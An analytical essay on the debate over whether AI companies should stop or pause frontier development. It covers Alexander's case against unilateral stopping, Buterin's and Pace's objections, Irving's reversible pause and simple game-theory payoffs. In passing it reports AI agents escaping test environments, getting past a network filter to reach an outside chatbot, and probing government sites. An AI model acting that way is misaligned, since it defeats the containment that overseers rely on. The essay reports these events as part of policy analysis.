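In Greenblatt's Plan C, the company uses its months to prepare a quick and possibly "janky" handoff of the remaining work to AI systems. This is a more modest goal than solving alignment, because the company only needs a system it can trust with the next round of alignment research. It hopes this system will do better than its makers could.

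Greenblatt's Plan D helps explain why Alexander objects so strongly to telling alignment researchers to quit. Even in a company whose leaders don't care much about safety, a few people with some compute might find a flaw in time or persuade someone to fix it. SURA's demand that employees quit would empty that team too, probably before any other, since its members are the most likely to accept the argument.

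How the companies would use the months is less settled than the timetable. AI 2040's supplements include an alignment roadmap for a responsible company in that scenario's Plan C, with many notes on how its decisions should change if events go differently. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reproduces the roadmap's disclaimer, which describes the roadmap as "a very rough draft" to be treated as internal research notes. So some of the people who have thought hardest about using up a lead don't yet have a finished plan for doing it.

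Alexander accepts in his reply to Buterin that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he doesn't think this justifies a unilateral stop. If the companies never pause, though, the people who stayed will have helped to win an ordinary race, and the capabilities they contributed count against the plan.

### How his view developed

Alexander doubted AI companies long before most of his circle would criticize them. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the alignment community, says the community was long reluctant to challenge these companies and finds very few discussions of the subject before ChatGPT. It lists Alexander's early objection to OpenAI as one of the most notable.

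By 2022 Alexander had worked out most of his current case. He asked why people who feared AI didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies, and imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. Part of his explanation was that people worried about safety had founded or helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and kept investing in such companies. He also argued that a campaign to shame AI developers would do the most damage to companies whose leaders could be shamed, which he then took to be those three.

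He expected Facebook and Salesforce to benefit. Salesforce is nowhere near the frontier today, and xAI, which is near it, didn't exist when he wrote. His general point still holds, but the examples show how hard it is to predict which companies would take over the lead.

Parts of his Plan C were already there. Alexander wrote that it would be much more pleasant to have a single team with a clear lead, able to study safety at its own pace. He noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sometimes talked of slowing down near superintelligence, and suggested that other friendly companies might agree to join him. He thought the case for turning against the companies was fairly weak, because they funded good safety teams, gave them access to the newest models, and might cooperate on stopgap measures.

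He was less sure about governments. American rules wouldn't bind China, and he thought a deal with China sounded really hard, though perhaps easier than solving alignment. He would accept regulations that let only three big companies do advanced research, slowly, though as "a sort of" libertarian he disliked the idea. He also doubted that good intentions would last. Anthropic was new and advertised itself as the safer alternative to OpenAI, and he joked that it was probably only a matter of time before it built the thing it had warned about. His 2026 fallback relies on such companies keeping their principles when it matters most.

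The biggest change since then is that Alexander takes an international deal more seriously. In 2022 he complained that whenever he asked AI policy experts what the plan was, they thought somebody else was working on it. By July 2026 he was presenting AI 2040's Plan A to his readers as a wish list and a positive vision. That gave him a plan for the best case, but he still needed one for the likelier case in which governments ignored it.

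Alexander's October defence of the company leaders' sincerity supports this part of his case. He argued that the supposed corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. A fallback that relies on executives choosing to stop is worth protecting only if they mean what they say about the danger. They would also have to act on their fears at great sacrifice, which sincerity alone doesn't guarantee.

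Others had divided the strategies in two before Alexander. In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner against building superintelligence, asked his readers whether they sided with the part of the AI safety community that wanted to race to superintelligence safely or the part that didn't want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* replied that this framing was counterproductive and instead proposed two plans, which are close to Alexander's two headings. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race can't be stopped.

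The earlier post, though, treats the plans as much more compatible. Its author, a self-described alignment pessimist who was moving to work on Plan 1, insists that the two "are not opposed to each other". The author wants each side to support the other and worries that asking people to pick one will drive the sides apart. Alexander agrees that people should support both plans, but thinks one popular way of pursuing the first would wreck the second.

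A commenter on the same post had already pointed out that someone who isn't trying to stop the race will want careful companies to move faster, which is bad for anyone who is trying to stop it. Another participant mentioned a hybrid that some people find attractive, in which a developer races to build frighteningly capable systems, uses them to rally world leaders, and then gives up its lead. Under that version, the fallback might be the most likely route to a global pause. It would also give careful companies a good-sounding reason to race, whether or not they intend to stop.

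### Whether SURA is a consensus

Alexander claims there is a consensus for SURA, while Mowshowitz denies there is a consensus for working only on a global pause. These claims don't quite contradict each other, because a person could work only on a treaty and never ask anyone to resign. But Alexander defines SURA as having no plan for what to do if the race continues, so a community that still prepares for that hasn't adopted SURA as he defines it.

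Both men are reporting impressions of people they know, and the other evidence is mixed. The amount of criticism Pace describes and the high scores for Irving's and Grace's posts suggest that many of these people reject Alexander's position. But Grace wrote her post because people around her kept disagreeing with her. In her experience, the "sophisticated and worldly position" is to worry about over-regulating AI, and some of her acquaintances think of the public as a "wild and crazy god" that would be risky to awaken. People with those worries are unlikely to demand that every AI company shut down tomorrow.

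Funding is harder to dismiss as evidence than impressions are. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* estimated in late 2025 that far more money was going to making an AI race go well than to stopping it, and argued that even people with higher hopes for the first approach should therefore put their next dollar into the second. This is one person's year-old estimate, and it covers donors rather than forum opinion. But if it was roughly right, the fallback of making a race go well had most of the funding a year before Alexander defended it. Criticism of AI companies has clearly become more common and more respectable among the people he knows, but "consensus" overstates how far it has gone.

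## The case for refusing to build, whatever rivals do

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were calling for a halt well before Alexander named the idea. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff have studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the world should ban large AI training runs indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. He and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, however careful or well-meaning its makers.

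Both men set out these views before the label SURA existed, so their work doesn't show whether they would accept Alexander's description, but it fits them poorly. They appeal to governments more than to companies, and the worldwide ban they want falls under Alexander's Plan A. They have also thought about what to do if somebody keeps racing, which is why Yudkowsky brought up bombing. They don't offer a plan for a world in which governments never act, which Alexander would count as a serious omission. But if they are right about the danger, no such plan could work, because superintelligence would be just as deadly if a careful company built it.

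MIRI's latest campaign targets the public. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a thread of quick posts on LessWrong, describes a video that MIRI intends to show in cinemas, with outdoor advertising in New York. rcc quotes MIRI's chief executive complaining that the public "never agreed to the risks" of the companies' race. rcc is glad that MIRI is spending money on this but doubts that the video will persuade newcomers, since it never explains why superintelligence would threaten them. The chief executive's complaint is awkward for any company that defends itself as the lesser evil, because even a careful company hasn't asked the public's permission.

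Some people have acted on the view without adopting a label. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a senior employee at Anthropic, resigned because he believed that AI capable of improving itself had a real chance of causing human extinction. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, admits that he thought little of the news until a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face helped turn it into a national story. Alexander worries about departures like Coxon's, from a company that had presented itself as the safer alternative.

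### A prohibition or a presumption

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need much ethical theory, because if every superintelligence kills everyone, nobody should build one. The moral argument matters more for people with less extreme estimates, such as an engineer who thinks their own company's system would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and a rival's a 30% chance. According to that argument, the engineer should refuse to do the work even though helping their own company win seems to make the world safer.

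In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked each person's special responsibility for what they themselves do.

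The engineer is in George's position, with higher stakes. Supporters of refusal hold that it is wrong to work on something with a serious chance of killing everyone, even if a worse person would otherwise do the work. They also hold that building frontier AI is work of this kind. If both claims are true, the engineer should stop, whatever the rival does next.

Someone can hold the moral claim as a strict prohibition that no benefit outweighs. But many ambitious technologies have some conceivable path to disaster, so a ban on work that might kill everyone needs a threshold for how likely the disaster must be. Before the first atomic test in 1945, for example, Manhattan Project physicists worked out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it couldn't. Deciding where to put the threshold requires weighing odds, which a strict prohibition was supposed to make unnecessary.

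A strong presumption against building avoids this problem. Mowshowitz treats refusal as the default. He writes that stopping is the obvious thing to do, and that a person needs "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. He says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but that the work does seem evil by a deontologist's standards.

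Alexander's disagreement with Mowshowitz is narrower than it sounds. Both accept that there could be a good enough reason to build, but Alexander believes "someone worse will do it otherwise" is one and Mowshowitz doesn't.

That reason deserves some suspicion, since almost everyone in the race can use it. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of all four leading American companies see themselves as the lesser evil, but at most one of them can be running the most careful company.

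The reason also fails if the careful company's presence speeds up the race enough. If the two companies in the engineer's example are equally likely to finish first, the overall chance of extinction is 22.5%. It rises to 30% if the careful company drops out, so staying in the race seems well worth it. But a second strong competitor probably makes the race faster, which leaves everyone less time for safety. If the extra speed raises each company's risk by a third, to 20% and 40%, the overall chance with both racing is also 30%. Any larger increase makes staying the worse choice.

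These figures are invented, but a real engineer would be guessing too, and would have a salary and valuable shares that depended on the answer. This is a good argument for the presumption but not for the strict prohibition, because someone with solid evidence that their company greatly reduced the danger would have the good reason Mowshowitz asks for.

### Buterin's essay

Vitalik Buterin is less concerned with the size of the risk than with people who feel sure that they should be the ones to take it. A closed race looks bad to him on either of two forecasts. He thinks people who expect AI to be a technological revolution on the scale of industrialisation will naturally want all of humanity to share it. Others think a superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and he thinks they will naturally wonder whether companies that agree with them and keep building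 at full speed are a death cult.

Buterin then compares Alexander's Plan C with a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur. He finds Suhail's tone domineering and jingoistic, and Alexander's wise and careful. But he thinks both make the same argument, that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore accelerate to have time for the necessary good things before the bad guys catch up.

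This is only partly fair to Alexander. Plan C includes a halt on the brink of superintelligence, and Alexander himself calls it "a dangerous plan", though he finds it hard to think of a better one if the global pause fails. He also complains that newer members of his community take Plan C for "some kind of accelerationist plot". But the plan puts the race before the halt. Until the halt, an outsider can't tell a company following Plan C from one that simply wants to win, and if the halt never comes, there will have been no difference between them.

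#### The conflict with Alexander's earlier writing

Buterin's longest argument is that Plan C contradicts the ethics Alexander taught him. In the 2010s Alexander wrote a series of popular essays about how to treat opponents. Buterin takes their central idea to be similar to the Golden Rule, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

His main example is "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", in which Alexander distinguished symmetric from asymmetric weapons. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric, because a bad person's punch hurts as much as a good person's, and Hitler could stir a crowd as well as Martin Luther King could. Logical debate is asymmetric, because under good conditions it works better for the side that is right. Alexander warned that people who rely on symmetric weapons can at best hope "to win by coincidence".

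By this standard a race to build AI is a poor weapon. Chips and talented engineers are as useful to a careless company as to a careful one, and the race probably favours the careless company because it doesn't spend money and time on precautions.

Buterin also thinks that people are too quick to see conflicts as good against evil. He quotes a Chinese podcast about the "block size war", a bitter dispute among Bitcoin users over how the network should grow, in which both sides believed they were just and made real sacrifices. If most conflicts are like this, someone who shows an opponent no mercy will often be attacking a person with equally good reasons. This lesson is harder to apply to AI because the two sides often disagree about a fact. If alignment is as hard as Alexander fears, a company that ignores it can kill everyone, however sincere it is. But Plan C requires somebody to decide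 which companies are the careful ones, and Buterin's warning is useful for that decision.

Whether Plan C fails his Golden Rule test depends on how one states the rule behind it. If everyone followed the rule "race, because you are more trustworthy than your rivals", everyone would race. But Alexander would say his rule is "stop if the others will stop, and otherwise try to make sure that somebody careful wins". If every company followed that rule and could check on the others, the result would be a global pause, just as if everyone followed SURA.

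The two rules lead to different results when only some companies follow them, or when each company waits for another to stop first. Companies that would all gladly stop together can keep racing for years because none is sure the others would stop. SURA breaks this deadlock, but a company that follows it may stop alone. Alexander's rule avoids that risk but can leave the deadlock in place.

#### Large and small coalitions

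Buterin attributes the change he sees in Alexander to a social shift in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI scene, from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. He thinks both the crude and the refined arguments for acceleration come from this shift. In his account, as described in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), earlier technologists admired open-source software, decentralised cryptography and internet protocols that anyone could use without permission, while people in AI now argue about which companies, countries or elites should be in control.

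EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) sets out Buterin's more practical objections. Plan C assumes that people can align a powerful system and separate what makes it capable from what makes it safe, and that the leader can stay in control during a frantic race. It also assumes, in effect, that there is only one trusted group. If several laboratories adopt the plan, each may see the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat. The good companies then race one another while all saying they are protecting the public. Buterin expects the pressure to stay ahead to reward secrecy and to keep reducing the number of people who count as trustworthy.

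Alexander's joint pause is supposed to prevent this, but the companies would have to agree on who belongs in it. That may be difficult for competitors with a history of splitting over safety, as when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. They might also break the agreement once they made it.

According to EconoTimes, Buterin takes Plan C to include a step in which the winner gets everyone else to halt and then shares out the gains. Alexander's own description ends when the careful companies release their system, but he needs something like this extra step, since the danger remains if careless companies can still finish theirs. Whoever can make the whole world stop has enormous power, and people outside the leading countries have good reason to ask what they would get in return. EconoTimes reports that Buterin thinks they would get little, because the big companies' plans for sharing wealth focus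 on their own countries' populations and give nobody else an enforceable claim.

This objection also applies to some of the alternatives. A treaty negotiated by the United States and China would be the work of a small coalition, at least until other countries joined. The objection is separate from the one about extinction, because someone could be confident that a company would align its system and still not want that company to run the world.

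Buterin himself favours an approach he calls d/acc rather than a halt to AI development. It means developing defensive technologies and spreading them widely so that no single organisation gains a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would divide a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, among several jurisdictions so that nobody held the complete set. He sympathises with Chinese and other laboratories that publish their weights for anyone to download, a practice that many people who fear superintelligence regard as reckless. He is aware of the tension, and he uses part of his essay to consider how he would approach AI safety if he worried more about superintelligence and about open weights.

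He offers SURA as one option for employees who think their company's work is too dangerous. They could also move to work devoted entirely to social benefit, or leave quietly and with dignity. SURA in Alexander's sense allows no such alternatives, so the essay, though one of the best known in defence of SURA, doesn't quite defend that version of it.

### Alexander's reply and Pace's analogies

Alexander answered that he had never given up on cooperation. In the passage that Pace quotes, he says he favours "symmetric weapons" (presumably a slip for asymmetric ones) and bargains that benefit both sides, which is why his first two choices are mutual pauses. If people's best efforts to strike such a bargain fail, he sees no duty to pressure the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He compares the situation to voting for Democrats, arming Ukraine, keeping nuclear weapons and staying on Twitter,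 all cases in which people hate a contest but don't want to leave it to someone worse.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he has abandoned his principles, because someone can believe in the Golden Rule and still lock the door at night. It is a weaker answer to the charge about good guys, because each comparison depends on everyone knowing which side is better.

Alexander also says that thinking about any of his analogies is better than asking, with more and more exclamation marks, why people who oppose the doom machine are building it. Buterin had opened his essay with almost that question, in capital letters. It is still a fair question, and comparing AI companies to Democrats or honest Twitter users doesn't answer it.

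Pace's replacements put the doom machine, or something like it, in the better side's hands:

- Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are raising an army to overthrow it. A group of citizens raises its own army to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. The government breaks up the cartels' army. Should it reward the citizens or arrest them too?
- Firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would blot out the sun and kill everyone. Badistan secretly builds enough of them to blackmail the leading power, Goodistan. Thirdistan finds out and starts its own stockpile, so that it can seize power first and deal with Badistan afterwards. If Goodistan foils Badistan, how should it treat Thirdistan?
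- A social network called TwitBook is so addictive that its users are dying, and it may eventually kill everyone. Its competitor, FaceSpace, is just as deadly, but its makers plan to fix it once everybody still alive has joined, or perhaps to persuade people to give up social media. Should a decent person join FaceSpace or condemn both?
- A company that worked on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device, because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's and "slightly smarter about safety". Should an employee stay?

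Pace clearly expects readers to condemn both sides each time. But in the Mexico and Goodistan cases he changes the question by putting the reader in the role of a government that can punish both groups and has already defeated the worse one. Alexander could agree that this government should arrest everybody, because a world authority able to stop all AI developers would be enforcing the global pause he wants. Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can stop the cartels. Pace's two cases do show that "we only did it to get there before them" is a bad excuse once the threat has gone.

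The doomsday company example is closer to a real employee's choice. But if the company is only "slightly" safer than its rival, its effect on the speed of the race could easily cancel out the benefit of its winning. Alexander thinks the difference between companies is large enough to matter a great deal.

Arming Ukraine and joining FaceSpace make a useful pair, because each puts a person in the middle of a contest that they can't stop.

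| Feature of the AI race | Supplying Ukraine | Joining FaceSpace |
|---|---|---|
| The worse side carries on if the better side withdraws | kept | kept |
| The better side's own product could kill everyone | dropped | kept |
| The better side's product is less dangerous than its rival's | kept, if Ukraine uses its weapons with more restraint | dropped |
| The better side's work speeds up its rival | dropped | dropped |
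| The better side plans to stop before its product becomes deadly | dropped | dropped |
| Nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is | dropped | mostly dropped, since users are already dying |

Each analogy omits the fact most inconvenient for its author. Alexander's arms manufacturer can't accidentally destroy Ukraine while trying to defend it. Pace's engineers release a platform that kills people and promise to fix it later, while Plan C has the companies fix problems before release.

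The missing features can be put back. Suppose Ukraine's suppliers were working on a bomb with a one in seven chance of destroying the world when first tested, and Russia's engineers were close to finishing one with worse odds. Few people would be sure either that a good engineer should join the Ukrainian project or that everyone should leave it. Or suppose that FaceSpace was harmless until it reached a billion users, and that its makers had promised to stop at 900 million and work on the problem. Joining would look less crazy, though a sensible person would want a reason to trust the promise.

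The analogies are much less persuasive when they resemble the AI race more closely. The remaining disagreement is about how much safer the careful company is, how much it speeds up everyone else, and whether it will stop.

### What follows from the moral premise

If it is wrong to work on something with a serious chance of killing everyone, even to keep it from someone worse, then a researcher who believes frontier AI is such a thing, and whose job is to make it more capable, should stop. By the same reasoning, Coxon was right to leave, even if his departure made the world slightly more dangerous. Alexander's concern about damaging the fallback doesn't refute this, because the premise rules out a better result as an excuse.

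That is a strong conclusion, but it supports only part of SURA. Alexander's definition also covers alignment researchers, who look for flaws in the system instead of making it more powerful. Their work may help the company sell its models and hire idealistic people, so they are partly involved in the project. But a doctor who treats soldiers isn't fighting the war as a gunner is, and someone could refuse to build AI while still agreeing to inspect it. Pace's employee, who is asked to build the device, has a much clearer duty to leave than they do.

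A duty to stop also doesn't include a duty to raise awareness. A person could satisfy the prohibition by resigning and saying nothing publicly. To argue that this person should also warn the public, supporters need another premise, perhaps that people who know of a danger owe a warning to those it threatens. The MIRI executive's remark about consent suggests such a premise.

National bans need a separate argument, because a government that allows companies to build AI isn't building it itself, and it has a duty to protect its citizens from other countries' systems as well as domestic ones. A strict prohibition on building also conflicts with Geoffrey Irving's idea of a pause that ends if nobody follows, because the company would be doing wrong again as soon as it resumed. Someone who holds only a presumption against building could support such a pause, and could say that the failed attempt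 had given the company a better reason to continue building.

Refusing to take part is different from demanding that others refuse, and Alexander mostly objects to the demand. A person might think it wrong to work at Anthropic and decline a job there, yet not press its most careful employees to resign, because careless people would replace them.

Decker thinks the demand also does harm because a company will listen to critics only if it believes they might one day be satisfied. If critics treat working at an AI company as proof that someone isn't a decent person, he argues, executives will hear every warning as a ploy, like a ceasefire offer from an enemy who needs time to regroup. He compares this to climate change, which he says some people denied largely because they feared the policies that would follow from admitting it. This is a plausible account of how executives react, although Decker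 offers no evidence from AI companies. It also has no bearing on whether the moral claim is true.

Consequentialists can reject the premise. To them, who does the work matters only as far as it affects how likely everyone is to die. They can accept every fact about the danger and still tell the engineer to stay, if staying lowers the total risk. They can also say that someone who refuses in order to keep a clear conscience, and so makes extinction more likely, has put that conscience ahead of several billion lives.

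But consequentialists don't have to side with Alexander. A consequentialist who doubts that people judge their own case fairly may conclude that a firm rule against building dangerous AI would have better results than letting each company decide whether it is the exception. Much of what Buterin says is compatible with this, and so is Mowshowitz's presumption. However, such a rule works best when nearly everyone follows it, and the companies least worried about AI are the least likely to do so. A consequentialist who supports SURA therefore has to show that a few conscientious people would do some good by stopping on their own.

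## The case for a reversible pause by one company

A company that stops alone could do some good if its rivals then stopped too, and it could limit the harm by resuming if they didn't. Irving calls this "the good version of unilateral pausing". He has worked at AI companies himself. The 80,000 Hours podcast, which interviewed him, introduces him as the cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence.

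His version has these parts:

- One frontier company, which he suggests could be OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped capability research. It can stop only its frontier training runs, or it can also stop the small experiments meant to make later models more capable.
- The company defines the pause on its own terms, using its existing teams and projects.
- It offers to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen that definition over time, so that it fits what they do as well.
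- It moves people to alignment and product work instead of firing them.
- It resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause.

The second part solves the practical problem of defining what to pause. A treaty has to define a training run in words that cover Google, a Chinese start-up and a company that is trying to cheat. A single company doesn't need such a broad definition, because its managers know which projects make the next model more capable and can quickly tell those teams what to stop. The company's definition will be rough and will fit other companies less well, but Irving thinks a rough pause already in place is a good starting point for a common one.

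### When the condition applies

Much of the argument over pausing alone comes from people using the same words for different plans.

| | Unconditional pause | Mutual promise | Reversible pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company stops | at once | when rivals stop or agree to | at once |
| What it does if rivals keep racing | stays stopped | never stops | resumes |
| What it must judge about rivals | nothing | whether they have stopped, before it stops | whether they have followed, before it resumes |

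Alexander defines SURA as the demand for an unconditional pause. Irving's first objection is that Alexander attacks this weak version of the case for a pause and concedes as much late in the essay. Irving thinks the essay's conclusions fail against limited or conditional pauses.

The charge is partly fair. Some people do believe that a company should stop and stay stopped, so Alexander didn't invent his opponents. But the harms he describes, such as careful people leaving the race for good, come from the part of SURA that Irving drops. Alexander's later analogies to surrender and disarmament, which Pace quotes, have the same limitation, because an army that holds its fire for a week and invites the enemy to do the same hasn't surrendered or disarmed. "Against SURA" misleads readers who finish it believing that it has refuted the case for every pause by one company. Alexander concedes late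 in the essay that it hasn't, but that doesn't help much.

The second charge concerns the mutual promise. People have suggested versions of it for years. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that all frontier developers pause certain work when safety tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. Alexander assumes that such a promise is "strictly easier" to get than a plain pause. Irving denies this because keeping the promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals.

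A decision to stop training on a given date avoids a problem with promising to stop when a competitor does, which is that people can dispute whether the competitor has stopped. Suppose Anthropic had promised to stop whenever OpenAI did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. But OpenAI was still selling its products and might restart training within weeks, so Anthropic's lawyers could have argued, perhaps correctly, that this was a repair and not a pause, and that the promise didn't apply.

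But Irving's plan runs into the same ambiguity later. Before it resumes, his company must decide whether its rivals have followed, and the evidence will be no clearer than it was before. The pause still has a real advantage, because the company has already stopped and its researchers are working on alignment while everyone argues, whereas under a mutual promise it would keep racing as long as there was doubt. However, a company that is losing money will be tempted to decide the question in favour of resuming.

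### A game with two companies

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how much reversibility can matter. Two companies each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs measure how good the first company thinks each result is.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First company pauses | 4 | 1 |
| First company races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pausing is better when p is greater than 1/2.

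Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If the rival has the same payoffs, both companies prefer pausing together to any other outcome. But each should race if it thinks the other probably will.

Now suppose the first company can resume if nobody follows. It loses some time but stays in the race, so pausing alone is worth 1.8 instead of 1. Pausing is then worth 1.8 + 2.2p, which is better than racing when p is greater than 1/6. The company should pause even if it thinks the odds are nearly five to one against the rival joining in.

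If we also change the value of racing alone to 5, because the company would rather win than see everybody stop, racing is worth 2 + 3p. That is now more than either kind of pause is worth, whatever p is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

Irving's proposal belongs to the middle case, in which a company loses little by stopping alone, so a modest chance that others will follow is enough to justify it. Alexander ranks a global pause as the best outcome, so he isn't describing a prisoner's dilemma either. His argument belongs to the first case, in which the rival probably won't pause and the careful company doesn't return to the race. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it see hardly any difference between the three outcomes in which somebody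 races, so for them almost any chance that others will follow justifies stopping.

The payoff of 5 fits governments and companies that mainly want to win. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that days after agreeing with Xi Jinping to coordinate on AI safety, President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. Amodei is harder to place because he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but also wants the whole industry to slow down. He may assign a payoff of 4 to a joint slowdown and a lower one to a joint halt.

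The table treats the rival's choice as fixed, but Irving relies most on a public pause to change that choice. Suppose the rival would never stop while the first company was racing. The first company then has no chance of racing alone, so it doesn't matter whether the payoff for that is 3 or 5. Racing gives it a certain 2, while pausing is a gamble on being followed. A reversible pause is better than racing if the chance of being followed is above 1/11, and a permanent pause is better than racing if the chance is above 1/3.

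### Would a temporary pause persuade anyone?

A rival might keep training while it waits for the pause to end, and benefit from a few months without its strongest competitor. On this view, a company that announces it will resume is telling everyone else that they can ignore the pause.

The game suggests that the opposite is often true. Suppose a rival would get 5 from racing alone, and payoffs build up evenly over time. If the first company stops for good, the rival gets 5 for the whole period by racing and only 4 by joining, so it has no reason to join. If the first company will resume, the rival gets 5 for a while and then 2, so it does better by joining unless the lone pause would last more than two thirds of the period. The threat to resume therefore makes the offer worth accepting. This reasoning fails if the rival can use the pause to build a lasting lead or finish the race.

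Countries have tried reversible pauses with nuclear tests. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev announced another halt, for a year. France suspended its tests the next spring, and the United States did the same that autumn and hasn't held a nuclear explosive test since. The Cold War had ended by then, which probably mattered more than Gorbachev's example. Still, the first attempt failed without doing the Soviet Union obvious lasting damage, and it didn't stop other countries from following the second. An AI pause would be harder to verify, because seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from another continent and nothing comparable exists for a training run.

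The American pause that Lifland proposes works the same way for a whole country. Unlike a company, a government can also impose export controls and negotiate a treaty.

Amodei has a theory of how rivals come to copy a company without any agreement, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company. Amodei doesn't apply the theory to a full stop, but if he is right, a pause by the leader would put unusual pressure on the others. However, a rival gives up less by adopting a safety practice than by halting, and the leader would lose some of its influence each week it stayed paused.

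### The lost lead

In June 2026, Anthropic called for developers to set up a way to slow down or pause together, and made the standard objection to pausing alone. It warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire, and even reduce overall safety, if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Decker makes a similar point about trailing companies catching up.

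Roger Dearnaley puts numbers on the objection in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls stopping alone "a bad bet" if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly and 60% when anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good result is 70%, and it falls to 60% if Anthropic leaves for good. If a joint pause would raise it to 85%, a permanent stop needs at least a 40% chance of leading to one to be worth the risk. The remaining question is how much of this objection applies to a pause that ends.

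If Anthropic instead pauses temporarily and its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 45%, a failed pause loses one percentage point, and pausing is worthwhile if the chance of being followed is above about 6%. Only Dearnaley's two figures come from the debate, and the rest are guesses, but the objection is clearly much weaker against Irving's plan than against SURA. To restore its force, a critic has to show that a short pause reduces the chance of finishing first by far more than five points, or that the chance of being followed is tiny.

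There is now some evidence of how much a pause sets a company back. Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, if research continues, a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

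These estimates measure different things, since a late product can hurt a company's sales while its researchers keep finding better methods. But Lifland's estimate complicates Irving's first element, which lets a company choose how much to stop. Halting only the big training runs risks little, but it also gains little and may not impress rivals. Halting the smaller experiments too would make the pause more meaningful but set the company back more. The payoff of 1.8 for pausing alone is therefore easiest to believe for the narrower pause, which is the least likely to influence anyone.

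### Investors and staff

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that short-term AI progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. Restarting after losing that momentum would be hard, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of low funding and interest. If this is right, pauses are much less reversible than they look.

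Grace finds this sort of worry strange. She compares it to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. But her point is about society, which can wait. A single company has bills to pay, and its investors can move their money to a rival that is still training models.

Irving's answer, in the fourth element of his plan, is that the company keeps its staff and puts many of them to work on products. He has also argued that businesses and households are so far from making full use of existing models that they could spend years learning to do so, even if all new training stopped. A paused company would therefore have plenty left to sell. This is a good reply about revenue but a weaker one about share prices, which depend on what investors expect from the next model, and about researchers who joined to train the most capable systems in the world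 and could do that at a competitor.

OpenAI has shown that a company can stop training and keep operating. In September 2026 it halted its newest models for the second time in three months, after an agent in a test environment found a gap in the network filter and reached an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, the halt covered training, evaluation and any use of the models with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers ran as normal. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, which suggests it doesn't see each halt as a threat to its survival. Nobody yet knows how investors would react to a six-month halt.

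### What counts as following

OpenAI's pauses also come closest to testing whether rivals follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after the August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause. Both companies were releasing some models more slowly or to selected partners first, but neither was stopping.

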